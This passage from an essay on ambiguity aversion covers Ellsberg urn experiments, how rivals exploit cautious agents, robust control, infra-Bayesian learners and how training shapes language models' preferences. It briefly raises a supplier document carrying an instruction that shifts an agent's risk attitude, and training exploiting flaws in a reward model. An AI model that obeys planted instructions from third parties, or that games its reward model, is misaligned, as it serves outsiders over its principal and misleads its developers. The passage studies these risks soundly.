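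That conclusion is too strong. Participants could bet on either symbol, so anyone with a hunch about which was more popular had a reason to prefer the urn. In one session, 60% of people sent a down-right arrow rather than a down-left one. A participant who guessed this had about a 60% chance of winning, compared with 50% for the coin. That ten-point advantage easily outweighs the typical aversion of two or three points. In the first experiment, a small hunch could improve the odds even more. If each of 27 other people has a 60% chance of sending a filled square, that symbol wins about 85% of the time.

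Chen acknowledges that people may have had a small aversion that better odds overcame. He also compares his results with those of earlier experiments, not with a control group whose urns the experimenter had filled.

Li, Fairley and Fenneman (2024), in *Does it matter how we produce ambiguity in experiments?*, made the comparison that Chen's study lacks. They measured the matching probabilities of 233 students, who chose their winning colours in advance and could win 15 euros. For one group, an experimenter had filled the urns. For another, two randomly chosen participants filled them without knowing what the task was, and then left. At an even chance, students gave up an average of 3.8 percentage points of winning probability to avoid the urns filled by the experimenter and 2.3 points to avoid those filled by participants.

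The difference was not statistically significant, nor were the differences from two other groups, whose urns depended on random draws or on the weather in distant cities. With about 58 people per group, the study could have missed a real difference of a point or two. Letting students choose their own colour had probably already removed much of their suspicion. But some aversion remained when no informed person had filled the urn, which Chen's explanation doesn't predict.

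Other studies are split. According to Chen's review, one found no aversion when fellow subjects filled the urn. Another set the mix by letting balls bounce down a slope of nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing why, and most people still avoided it. Suspicion of whoever filled the urn probably explains some people's choices but not everyone's. An AI system that copied these choices would avoid unknown odds even when there was nobody to suspect, so a developer should want it to learn the reason for suspicion rather than the habit of avoidance.

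### Hiding the odds of a good option

Suppose an agent has to choose between option A, which wins 45% of the time, and option B, which wins 60% of the time. The seller of A wants to stop the agent from choosing B, so they truthfully point out that the tests of B were small, and fund another test with a different method. The agent's best estimate for B is still 60%, but it now thinks the true figure could be anything from 40% to 80%. A maxmin agent compares 40% with 45% and chooses A, which lowers its chance of winning by 15 percentage points.

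A milder aversion offers more protection. Under alpha-maxmin, B is worth

40α + 80(1 − α) = 80 − 40α

percent, so the agent switches to A only if α is above 0.875. The typical α of 0.56 in the American survey makes B worth 57.6%, and an agent with that attitude would still choose it. But if A won 58% of the time, the same doubts would be enough to change its choice. Rivals can therefore exploit a mild aversion when the options are close, and a maxmin agent even when they are far apart.

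A rival can also mislead an ambiguity-neutral agent, but only by changing the agent's estimate. If the seller convinced the agent that B's chance of winning was equally likely to be 20% or 60%, the agent would estimate it at 40% and choose A. That requires biased or false evidence, which someone can check. Widening the range in both directions is harder to police because the rival can do it with true statements.

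Chen's paper cites a similar argument about criminal trials, made by Uzi Segal and Alex Stein in 2005, that prosecutors can push ambiguity-averse defendants into harsh plea bargains. Suppose a defendant faces ten years in prison if convicted, and the chance of conviction is somewhere between 30% and 70%. A neutral defendant who thinks the chance is 50% and cares only about the expected number of years would accept a deal of up to five years. A maxmin defendant would accept up to seven. The prosecutor handles many cases and can plan around the average.

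It is less clear that real defendants behave this way, because the American survey found slightly more ambiguity seeking than aversion for an even chance of a loss. An AI negotiator that followed maxmin would be easier to exploit than the people it represented.

### Why the odds are hidden

An agent can often choose better by asking who benefits from the missing information than by applying any fixed attitude to ambiguity. Suppose a test of B would show a success rate of 40%, 60% or 80%, each equally likely. Anyone who has the result can prove it. Each seller publishes a result if it would win them the sale, but the agent sees none.

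| Why there is no result | What it could be | Best estimate for B | Better choice | Maxmin agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has run the test | 40%, 60% or 80% | 60% | B | A |
| The seller of B has it and is keeping it quiet | 40% | 40% | A | A |
| The seller of A has it and is keeping it quiet | 60% or 80% | 70% | B | A |

B's seller would have published a figure of 60% or 80% for B, so silence from that seller is bad news about B. Silence from A's seller is good news about B, because that seller would have published a figure of 40%. A maxmin agent that keeps the range of 40% to 80% for B in every case always chooses A, which is right only when B's seller is withholding the figure.

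One could defend maxmin by letting its range of probabilities depend on who is silent about the odds. But that defense rests on reasoning about motives, which an ambiguity-neutral agent can use just as well.

The table would also make a good test for a language model. The researcher would keep the range fixed and change only who is withholding the result. A model that chose A in every row would probably have a general aversion to missing information, while one that chose B, A and B would be responding to motives.

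### Deliberate vagueness

Economists have studied how far someone can exploit ambiguity aversion. In ordinary mechanism design, the designer of an auction or contract announces its rules, and the participants respond. In an ambiguous mechanism, the designer commits to rules but keeps some of them hidden.

Alfredo Di Tillio, Nenad Kos and Matthias Messner showed in 2017 that a seller can earn more from an ambiguity-averse buyer this way. Suppose an item costs the seller nothing, and a buyer values it at either 100 dollars or 60, with equal probability. The seller doesn't know which. With a single posted price, the seller does best by charging 60 dollars and selling in both cases.

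Instead, the seller asks buyers how much they value the item. Anyone who answers "100" can buy it for 99 dollars. For anyone who answers "60", a sealed envelope contains one of two rules: they can buy the item for 60 dollars, or they get nothing. The seller has put the first rule in the envelope.

A maxmin buyer who values the item at 100 dollars is certain to gain 1 dollar by answering "100", but in the worst case gains nothing by answering "60". The buyer therefore answers "100" and pays 99 dollars. A buyer who values the item at 60 dollars loses nothing by telling the truth, and pays 60. The seller earns 79.50 dollars on average instead of 60. A neutral buyer who valued the item at 100 dollars and thought the two rules equally likely would answer "60", because an even chance of saving 40 dollars is worth 20 dollars, more than the certain gain of 1. If all the buyers were neutral and correctly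 anticipated how the seller chose the rules, no such scheme could earn more than the posted price.

A purchasing agent could easily encounter hidden odds, such as on a website that "may" offer a discount to customers who decline the first price. An agent that makes thousands of purchases could learn how often the discount appears, but only if it sometimes declines the first price.

Subir Bose and Ludovic Renou showed in 2014 that a designer can also create ambiguity through communication. Before the main mechanism runs, participants receive messages from a device that the designer has only partly specified. These messages make participants unsure about each other's information. The designer can then achieve outcomes that no fully specified mechanism could.

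Dorian Beauchêne, Jian Li and Ming Li applied a related idea to persuasion in 2019. In the standard theory, a sender chooses a test and commits to reporting its result. In their version, the sender can commit to a set of possible tests without revealing which one is in use, and can sometimes do better than with any single test.

To see the danger, suppose everyone knows that option B has a 60% chance of working. The seller of option A builds a device that detects whether B will work and prints X or Y. Under one code, X means that B will work and Y means that it won't. Under the other, the meanings are reversed. The seller doesn't say which code the device uses.

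If the device prints X, a maxmin agent that updates each prior separately finds that B has a 100% chance of working under one code and a 0% chance under the other. The same is true if the device prints Y. The agent therefore switches to A, with its known 45% chance, whatever the device prints. A neutral agent that thinks the codes equally likely stays at 60% and chooses B. The seller has changed the maxmin agent's choice with a message that contains no usable information, much as the address changed the choice of the doctor who was diagnosing flu and tuberculosis.

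The receiver can avoid this trick by planning ahead. Before the device prints anything, always choosing B has a 60% chance of success under either code, and always choosing A has a 45% chance. Xiaoyu Cheng made this point in reply to Beauchêne and his co-authors. If the receiver chooses a response to every message in advance, and both sides follow maxmin, the sender never gains from an ambiguous test.

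The protection is not complete. Cheng, Klibanoff, Mukerji and Renou later found that ambiguous messages can still help a sender who is not so cautious, though not when the receiver has only two options, as in the example. Hill (2020), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that theorists have stated the consistency principle wrongly, and that a better version doesn't conflict with ambiguity aversion. A designer who builds in the aversion still has to make sure that the agent plans for messages from people who want to confuse it.

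### Changing the agent's attitude

A rival might find it easier to change the agent's level of caution than its beliefs about the options. Most of the evidence on this concerns risk, not ambiguity.

*Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) measures the manipulability of risk aversion in ten models, including GPT-5, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Each model faced a standard series of ten choices between two lotteries. The safer lottery pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher amount rises from 10% to 100% over the series, and a risk-neutral agent switches to the riskier lottery at the fifth choice. Each model answered 35 times when told to be "highly cautious and risk-avoiding" and 35 times when told to love taking risks. The manipulability score is the distance between its average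 answers under the two instructions.

Eight of the ten models shifted substantially. DeepSeek-chat took more risks when told to be cautious. The smaller Llama 3.1 model hardly shifted, but Mazyaki and colleagues recorded 138 unwanted answers from it in 450 requests, so its steadiness may not reflect a firm attitude.

Mazyaki and colleagues consider manipulability a virtue, because an assistant that can't adopt its user's attitude can't represent the user. That is right if the user writes the instruction. But an agent that reads suppliers' documents might find a similar instruction in one of them, and if it adapts easily to its user, it could also adapt to someone else. They didn't test this. A developer would have to make the agent accept such instructions only from its principal.

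Other research suggests limits to this flexibility. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that the extra caution from alignment tuning persists under prompts meant to reduce it. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* (2025) found that personality prompts changed GPT-4o's attitude to risk, but could not reliably produce every kind of behaviour. Liu, Tang and colleagues, in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, found that models made reasonable choices for different personas in simple settings and did worse in more complex ones.

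*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) is the study that comes closest to testing ambiguity. Its agents forage where predators may attack, and have to learn the chances of an attack from experience. The researchers used a short persona text to vary the agents' attitudes, but summarised each agent's attitude with a measure of risk, so the method doesn't separate dislike of danger from dislike of unknown odds.

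The main evidence that an outsider could change a model's attitude to ambiguity itself still comes from emotional steering of its urn choices. Running the stepwise urn test under a cautious persona and an adventurous one would show how much A changes, and any change would reflect the model's attitude to ambiguity, not risk.

### A fixed rule or a model of the opponent

The next table gives three agents' actual chances of winning in two earlier examples. In one, an opponent fills the urn after hearing the colour. In the other, the seller of option A has cast doubt on option B.

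| Agent | Opponent fills the urn | Rival casts doubt on B |
|---|---|---|
| Maxmin with a fixed range | 45% | 45% |
| Neutral, ignores motives | 30% | 60% |
| Neutral, judges motives correctly | 45% | 60% |

The agent that judges motives correctly does at least as well as the others in both cases. The maxmin agent always has at least a 45% chance of winning, but only because both examples include an option with a known 45% chance. If the best known option had a 10% chance, a rival who could widen B's range of possible odds down to 5% would make the maxmin agent choose the 10% option. This guarantee helps little when a rival can cast doubt on every good option.

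Maxmin has an advantage when the agent can't tell who its opponents are. Suppose in the past one in ten fillers was hostile and heard the agent's colour before filling the urn. A neutral agent puts its chance of winning at 48% and prefers the unknown urn to the known 45%. Other people notice they can profit from this, and soon half of the fillers are hostile. The agent's actual chance falls to 40%, but it keeps choosing the unknown urn until it revises its estimate. If thousands of copies of the same model use the same estimate, an opponent who finds the weakness in one copy can exploit them all.

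A developer can reduce this danger without making the agent averse to all unknown odds. Before release, the developer can ask how much an opponent could gain by studying the agent's policy, and have testers play that opponent. After release, the agent can compare its wins with its estimates and become more suspicious when it loses more often than it estimated. If the actual chance of winning is 40%, an agent that expected 48% would on average be eight wins short after 100 bets. That shortfall suggests the estimate was too high, but it could still be bad luck. Copies of the agent that pool their results would detect the problem much sooner than one agent alone.

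## When the agent's model of the world is wrong

An agent that wins less often than it expected can lower its estimate of its chance of winning, but only to a value it had considered possible. If none of its models of the world is right, more data can make it more confident in a wrong one.

Suppose an agent has two models of a new machine. In one, the machine works 40% of the time, and in the other it works 80% of the time. The agent gives them equal weight. In fact the machine works 60% of the time, and it succeeds in 60 of its first 100 trials. By Bayes' rule, the odds in favour of the 40% model are now

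(0.4 / 0.8)^60 × (0.6 / 0.2)^40 ≈ 10.5

so the agent is about 91% sure that the machine works only 40% of the time. Both models are wrong by 20 points, but 40 failures are very hard to square with an 80% success rate. After 300 successes in 500 trials, the odds are about 130,000 to 1. The agent will choose a known 50% chance over the machine, and further tests will only strengthen its opinion.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes model ambiguity from misspecification. Under model ambiguity, the agent trusts that one of its models is correct but doesn't know which. Under misspecification, it accepts that the correct model may not be among them. A maxmin agent with the same two models would make the same mistake about the machine, because its worst case is 40%.

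Adding more models is only a partial remedy. Allowing every success rate from 0% to 100% would fix the example, but would still leave out a machine that works well until the weather turns hot. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, argue that there are too many models close to any given one for a Bayesian to put a proper prior over them all. Even very flexible priors leave out most of the possibilities.

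Other agents make the world harder to model correctly. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who each assume that the other's strategy is on some list. A strategy that does well against everything on a list may not be on that list. If both players use such strategies, at least one faces an opponent whose strategy is not on their list.

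### A penalty for straying from the model

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent borrowed a response from engineering, in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001), and later work. The agent keeps its best model q, but imagines that an opponent can replace it with any other model p. The opponent pays a penalty that grows with the distance between the two:

V(f) = the minimum over all p of { E[u(f)] under p + λ · R(p, q) }

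The distance R is relative entropy, the sum over states of p(s) · log(p(s)/q(s)). It is zero when the models agree, and small when it would take a lot of data to tell them apart. The number λ measures how much the agent trusts its model. If λ is very large, the penalty for changing the model deters the opponent from doing so, and the agent maximises expected utility as usual.

The minimum has a simple formula that uses only the agent's own model:

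V(f) = −λ · log E[exp(−u(f)/λ)] under q

Suppose a bet pays 100 dollars with a probability of one half, utility equals dollars, and λ is 100. The opponent lowers the chance of winning to about 27%, which reduces the bet's expected value to about 27 dollars. The penalty for this change adds 11, so the agent values the bet at about 38 dollars. With λ at 1,000, it values the bet at almost 49 dollars.

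The rule is most cautious about rare disasters. For example, two options are each worth 10 dollars on average. The first pays 20 dollars or nothing with equal probability, and the second pays 20 dollars 99% of the time and loses 980 dollars the other 1%. With λ at 1,000, the agent values the first option five cents below its average and the second about seven dollars below. It evaluates the second as if the chance of disaster were 2.7% instead of 1%.

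But Hansen and Sargent show that with a single baseline model, this rule is the same as expected utility with extra risk aversion. An agent that applied it equally to Ellsberg's two urns would value every bet at 38 dollars, so it would not prefer the known urn. The rule produces Ellsberg's choices only if the agent trusts its model of the known urn more than its model of the unknown one.

### Doubt among models and doubt about all of them

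A government that sets a carbon tax has several climate models to consult, and all of them may leave out something important. Bocconi University's *When Models Are Wrong* uses this example to introduce the framework of Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*. They call the models that scientists have reasons to propose structured models, and put them in a set Q. Every other probability distribution is an unstructured model, which nobody believes in but which can stand in for whatever the scientists missed. Their rule is

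V(f) = the minimum over all p of { E[u(f)] under p + the distance from p to the nearest model in Q }

The unstructured models act as a "protective belt" around Q, and those further away affect the decision less.

This lets an agent treat its doubt about which model is right differently from its doubt about whether any of them is right. Suppose it has two models of the unknown urn, one with 30% red balls and one with 70%. It could weight them equally or assume the worse one, and in either case it could trust the models or apply the penalty rule to each. The table shows the value of a 100-dollar bet on red in all four cases, with λ set to 100 when the agent applies the penalty rule. Hansen and Sargent describe the agent in the top right, which has one prior but distrusts every model.

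| | Trusts its models | Doubts all its models |
|---|---|---|
| Averages over the two | $50 | $40 |
| Assumes the worse one | $30 | $21 |

The maxmin rule is in the bottom left. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues prove that, within their framework, an agent has no fear of misspecification exactly when it follows maxmin over Q. Such an agent dislikes not knowing which of its models is right, but fully trusts that one of them is. The agent in the top right is neutral toward ambiguity among its models but guards against all of them being wrong. So someone who worries that an AI system's models are wrong doesn't have to make the system averse to ambiguity among them.

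The belt doesn't protect against events to which every structured model gives zero probability. Relative entropy is infinite if p gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q, so the imagined opponent can make a disaster more likely only if at least one structured model allows it. If the climate models gave no chance to the collapse of an ocean current, that possibility wouldn't affect the rule's choice, however low λ was.

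### Infra-Bayesianism

Hansen and Sargent also wanted agents that stick to their plans as they learn, and say in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that relative entropy makes this difficult. In 2020, Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator writing as Diffractor introduced infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. Its update rule is designed to keep an agent's plans consistent. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) set out a simple version of the theory and built the first working agent that uses it.

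The agent's beliefs are a set of weighted measures. Each one has a probability distribution μ over possible histories, a weight w and an extra amount b, and values a payoff f at

w · E[f] under μ + b

At the start, w is 1 and b is 0, so this is an ordinary average. The agent compares plans by their lowest value over the set, as in maxmin.

When an ordinary Bayesian agent learns something, it deletes the histories that the evidence has ruled out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. An infra-Bayesian agent also deletes those histories, but first adds their contribution to expected utility to b. It then rescales the whole set of measures together rather than each one separately, so a measure that gave the evidence a low probability keeps a low weight. This rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks its plans.

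This prevents the pair of losing swaps described earlier, in which an agent trades a bet on red or yellow for one on black or yellow and then learns that the ball is not yellow. The table shows three of its measures before rescaling.

| Contents of the urn, besides 30 red | Value carried forward from yellow | Keep the bet on black | Swap back to red |
|---|---|---|---|
| No black, 60 yellow | $67 | $67 | $100 |
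| 30 black, 30 yellow | $33 | $67 | $67 |
| 60 black, no yellow | $0 | $67 | $33 |
| Lowest value | | $67 | $33 |

The agent keeps its bet on black, as it planned, instead of paying to swap back.

However, if yellow had offered no prize, the agent would have had nothing to carry forward. The lowest values would then be 0 dollars for black and 33 for red, so the agent would bet on red. Its choice between red and black therefore depends on a prize it can no longer win. Siniscalchi criticized a similar rule for the same reason.

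The theory lets the agent take the worst case over some uncertainties and average over others using ordinary prior weights. If the set contains only one measure, the agent behaves exactly like a Bayesian. Aryal and colleagues confirmed this for their agent in four simple tests.

A hypothesis can also be incomplete. "At least 40% of this supplier's deliveries are on time" might be true even if the supplier's behaviour is too complicated to model. Kosoy and Pathak study how to learn such hypotheses in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms after the levers of slot machines, and sees what each choice pays. Each hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for every arm, and an adversary may pick any of them in each round. The learner's regret over T rounds is

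T · V* − its expected total reward

where V* is the best reward per round that an agent could guarantee if it knew the true hypothesis but not the adversary's choices. This is a more modest target than the best arm in hindsight, and it is achievable without modelling the adversary.

Their learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true but assumes the worst about whatever that hypothesis leaves open. It tries the arm with the best worst case under its current guess, and widens the guess if the results don't fit. For one class of problems with linear structure, Kosoy and Pathak prove that an efficient program can keep regret to roughly the square root of T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient solution. The approach still assumes that some hypothesis on the list is true, although an incomplete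 hypothesis is much easier to get right than a complete one.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues tested whether this kind of caution helps when an agent's prior is badly wrong. In their two-armed bandit, one arm gives a reward of 1 with 70% probability and the other with 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, the agent has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The reported losses are consistent with a 1% chance per pull and runs of 100 pulls.

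The infra-Bayesian agent averages over which arm is better but takes the worst case over whether the world is safe or risky. The Bayesian agents put a probability on the world being risky. Regret here is the expected shortfall from the best policy for someone who knows which world it is.

| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
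| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the cautious agent did far better than the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, and exactly as well as the one with the right prior. Thompson sampling, a standard way to make a Bayesian agent explore, hardly helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which met a catastrophe in 64.5% of runs.

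In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led to high regret. The agent learns which arm gives a reward more often and then avoids that arm. Its regret of 39.6 equals that of pulling the better arm once and the worse arm 99 times.

The medians give a rough idea of when the caution is worth having. It saves 600 in a risky world and costs 39.2 in a safe one, so if x is the chance of a risky world, the two balance when

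600x = 39.2(1 − x)

which gives an x of about 6%. This is only illustrative, because medians don't combine in the way averages do, and in the safe-world rows the median leaves out the rare catastrophes altogether.

A Bayesian agent could have avoided the trap with a prior much less accurate than 99%. If the trap lowers the average reward by 10 per pull, the better arm is worth 0.7 − 10x, where x is the probability of the trap, and the other arm is worth 0.3. An ambiguity-neutral agent therefore avoids the better arm whenever it thinks x is above 4%, so a prior of 5% or 50% would have been enough. The experiment shows how much damage a confident, mistaken prior of 1% can do, but a designer could prevent that damage by choosing a less confident prior.

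The trap is also within the cautious agent's models. The designers told it that risky worlds were possible, and it avoided the better arm because it judged each arm by its worst case across those models. If they had left out the risky world, it would have pulled the better arm as readily as the Bayesian did.

A second bandit experiment in the same paper overstates the advantage of caution. One arm pays off with a probability between 30% and 70%, the other with a probability between 40% and 80%, and these probabilities can change every round. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second arm, which guarantees at least a 40% chance of a payoff. Each Bayesian agent it beats is certain that the two probabilities are at particular ends of their ranges, and some of these agents pick the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pick the second.

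### Pessimistic agents

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent meant to avoid disasters that its designers can't describe in advance. The agent starts with a prior over a very large class of world-models and updates it by Bayes' rule. Before each action, it selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a fixed threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the best worst case across those models.

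A pessimistic agent would rarely try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter also give it a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor decide when it seems likely that the mentor could do much better than the agent's own pessimistic estimate, or when that estimate is zero. They prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the chance that it asks for help falls towards zero.

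They prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This is because, for any event E, the class contains a model that matches the real world until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before E can count against this model. As long as the model stays in the top set, causing E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the mentor.

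The β required depends on that model's prior weight. The theorem limits the chance of a first-ever E to (1 − β) divided by that weight. If the weight is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires a β of 99.999999%, and a β of 95% guarantees nothing. Letting the mentor act alone at first should help, because the model's weight grows as the agent rules out other models.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's class of models includes the true world. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption nearly harmless by including every computable world, but then nobody can run the agent. So their result shows what pessimism could achieve for an ideal reasoner with an almost unlimited set of models, which is close to the opposite of an agent whose models are all wrong.

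Developers face a related problem when they train a language model against a reward model, a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. Training searches for answers that the reward model scores highly, so it tends to find answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose 100 answers all deserve a score of 50, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-rated answer will score about 75.

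A pessimistic developer could train several reward models and count only the lowest score each answer gets. If five models give one answer 7, 7, 7, 6 and 7, and another 10, 9, 10, 3 and 9, the second has the higher average but the first has the higher minimum. The disagreement over the second answer suggests that it may be exploiting a flaw. This method fails if the models share the flaw. Five models trained on ratings from people who are impressed by long answers will probably all overrate long answers.

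An ambiguity-neutral developer would also mark down scores that the models disagree about. If typical answers deserve 50 and the highest of 100 scores is probably a lucky error, the developer should adjust a top score of 75 back towards 50, and adjust it more when the reward model is noisier. This only corrects for having chosen the highest score, though from outside it looks like a dislike of uncertain scores.

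### What caution costs

Caution does the most harm when it keeps an agent from learning something. Suppose an agent has 1,000 orders to place. A known supplier delivers on time 50% of the time, and a new one does so either 30% or 70% of the time. The agent could give the new supplier 20 orders, then the rest if more than half of those arrive on time. Compared with the 500 on-time deliveries expected from the known supplier, this plan yields on average about 7 fewer if the new supplier's rate is 30% and about 190 more if it is 70%.

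A maxmin agent refuses the trial, even though it judges the whole plan in advance, because the worst case is slightly below 500. A neutral agent accepts unless it puts the chance of a good supplier below about 4%. Kosoy and Pathak's learner would also try the new supplier, because it would treat 30% and 70% as two hypotheses to test. The designer's choice of which uncertainties the agent should be averse to and which it should investigate can therefore matter more than the strength of its aversion.

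In *Feeling Optimistic?*, Beard, Butts and Gu (2023) built a planner with adjustable ambiguity aversion. It values each action by a weighted average of its best and worst cases, as alpha-maxmin does. They tested it on a simulated sailing boat with a broken rudder, which had to reach a goal while the wind shifted and reefs lined the edges of the map. The planner could simulate only a few hundred moves before each decision, so it had little information about where an action would lead.

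A boat that gave moderate weight to the best case earned about 10% more than one using a standard planner that ignores ambiguity, though some of that gain may come from other differences between the two planners. A fully cautious boat used the same planner as the moderately optimistic one but earned less, and it avoided the reefs only slightly better than the standard planner did. A fully optimistic boat took needless gambles. A little ambiguity seeking helped because it sent the boat towards places it hadn't explored.

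Someone also has to choose the set of models, or the λ that serves the same purpose. Hansen and Marinacci (2016) warn in *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* that if the set is too large, there may be little of value to say about the decision. A common answer, which Kasa takes from Hansen and Sargent, is to guard only against models that could plausibly have produced the data. After 60 successes in 100 trials, those are models with success rates of roughly 50% to 70%, and after 6,000 in 10,000 the range narrows to 59% to 61%.

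If there hasn't been a heatwave yet, the data can't rule out that a machine will fail in its first one. The penalty rule doesn't help decide whether to worry about that, because it treats all errors of the same statistical size alike. *Misspecification-Averse Estimation* (2026) offers a variant that first rules out some ways of being wrong and then penalises the rest. This is sensible, but the designer has to know which errors are plausible, and someone who knows that could also put that knowledge into a prior.

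If the set of models is so large that every action leads to disaster in at least one of them, all the worst cases are equal and the agent has no basis for choosing. Cohen and Hutter's agent then hands every decision to its mentor. That is fine for a robot with a patient supervisor, but an AI system that places thousands of orders a day would stop. They cite a 2003 study by Chris Gaskett which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good in practice. Stopping can also have consequences whose odds are unknown, as in the vaccine and power grid examples.

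### Whether the urn preference would help

People who avoid the unknown urn in the Ellsberg paradox face ambiguity, not misspecification. They know that it holds 100 red and black balls, so one of the 101 possible mixes must be right. In the framework of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, someone can dislike that situation while fully trusting their models. The human preference therefore need not be a rough version of the protection against misspecification in Hansen and Sargent's approach, although Giordani and Söderlind (2004) say that the paradox motivates that approach.

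A human-like agent would still have avoided the trap, though mostly for another reason. In the American survey's formula, with δ as distrust and α as the weight on the worst case, a chance π of something bad counts as

(1 − δ)π + αδ

With the survey's δ of 0.40 and α of 0.56, a 1% chance of a risky world counts as 23%, well above the 4% at which the agent should leave the better arm alone. With a neutral α of 0.5, it still counts as about 21%. Nearly all of the protection comes from distrusting the 1%, and hardly any from disliking ambiguity. (This stretches the formula, since the survey asked about chances of 10% or more, and about balls in a box.)

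The same distrust makes the agent overvalue long shots. It treats a 1% chance of winning 100 dollars as about an 18% chance, so it would pay up to 18 dollars for a ticket with an expected value of 1 dollar. A designer who wants protection against disasters without overpaying for long shots should make the agent less confident in its priors about disasters, without changing its attitude to ambiguity.

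For language models, copying the urn preference could even make misspecification worse. Anyone can check the odds of Ellsberg's known urn by counting the balls, but most probabilities that an AI system reads come from somebody's model. Suppose an engineer's model gives one bridge design a 2% chance of failure but leaves out floods, while records of similar bridges put another design's chance of failure between 1% and 4%. A system that has learned to prefer precise odds will lean towards the first design, because the 2% resembles the known urn's odds, whereas a system that allows for errors in the model will lean towards the second.

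A researcher could easily test this by offering a language model the two designs, first without mentioning floods and then with a note that the engineer's model ignores them. After reading the note, the language model should switch to the second design, or at least ask how often the river floods. If it still chose the design with the stated 2%, its preference for stated odds would be leading it to rely on the engineer's model despite good reason to doubt it.

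## How training passes the preference on and how it can be set

A language model could pick up its preference for stated odds at several stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and the result is a base model. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant, typically by having it imitate demonstrations and rewarding it for answers that human raters like or that a program verifies as correct.

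A developer who wants to change the preference needs to know which stage of training it comes from. If it comes from human ratings, removing textbooks from the training data would do little. Giving the raters better instructions would not help much either if the base model already had the preference.

### Four possible sources

The model may have learned the preference by predicting text. If a story describes someone choosing between Ellsberg's two urns, a good predictor will put the chance that they pick the urn with known odds at somewhat more than half. The model can predict this without being averse to ambiguity itself, because it can assign a single probability to each possible next word and still forecast the choices of people who avoid unknown odds. A base model should also reproduce the usual reversal, in which most people pick the unknown urn when the known one offers only a one-in-ten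 chance of winning.

A model may also learn the preference from demonstrations, the sample answers that people write for post-training. The writers may recommend options with known odds because those are easier to defend. Few sample answers are likely to involve urns, so the model would have to generalise from advice about savings or medical treatment.

Human ratings could turn a slight preference into a nearly unanimous one. Suppose raters compare two answers to the urn question and favour the one that picks the known urn 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these ratings scores that answer higher by

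log(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.2

In a common form of this training, the developer rewards high scores but penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best policy then multiplies the earlier odds of each answer by exp(score / c), where c is the strength of the penalty. If c is 0.05, the score gap of 0.2 multiplies the odds by about 55, so a model that was evenly split between the urns would pick the known one about 98% of the time.

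This would explain why models choose the known urn much more uniformly than people do, but it would not make them give up more of their chance of winning to choose it. If the raters are evenly split when the known urn's chance of winning falls to 47%, the two answers get the same score at that point, and a model that started out evenly split stays that way. Its matching probability is therefore 47%, much like a typical person's, but its choices switch very sharply when the chance moves above or below that point.

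Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings makes models' preferences more human-like. This is a conjecture, because they compared finished models with each other rather than the same model before and after that training.

Finally, the model may be repeating the textbook answer to a famous puzzle. If so, it would pick the known urn when the problem is recognisably Ellsberg's and show little preference when the same choice appears in a different story. Textbooks also include the point that an expected-utility maximiser can be indifferent, so the model's answer could depend on whether the question is about what people do or what they should do.

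| Source of the preference | Base model | After post-training | Urn problem in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | present, with human-like variation | present, perhaps more uniform | about as strong |
| Imitating demonstrations | weak | appears after the demonstrations | about as strong |
| Pleasing raters | weak | appears or sharpens after the ratings | about as strong |
| Repeating the textbook answer | present for urns | present for urns | weak |

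These sources can combine. Raters may reward a habit that the base model already had, for instance.

The fruit-importer version of the three-colour problem, described earlier, is some evidence against the textbook explanation, at least for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Evidence to distinguish the other three sources is harder to find. The urn experiments compared models across companies, sizes and reasoning modes, but did not compare a base model with its post-trained version. Researchers have made that comparison for other biases.

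### Biases before and after instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared base models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, which is training on example instructions and answers. It tested three biases, none of which involves unknown odds. The closest to ambiguity aversion is the certainty effect, which is in the same family as Allais's problem. One question offers the model either an 80% chance of $4,000 or a sure $3,000. The other offers either a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000.

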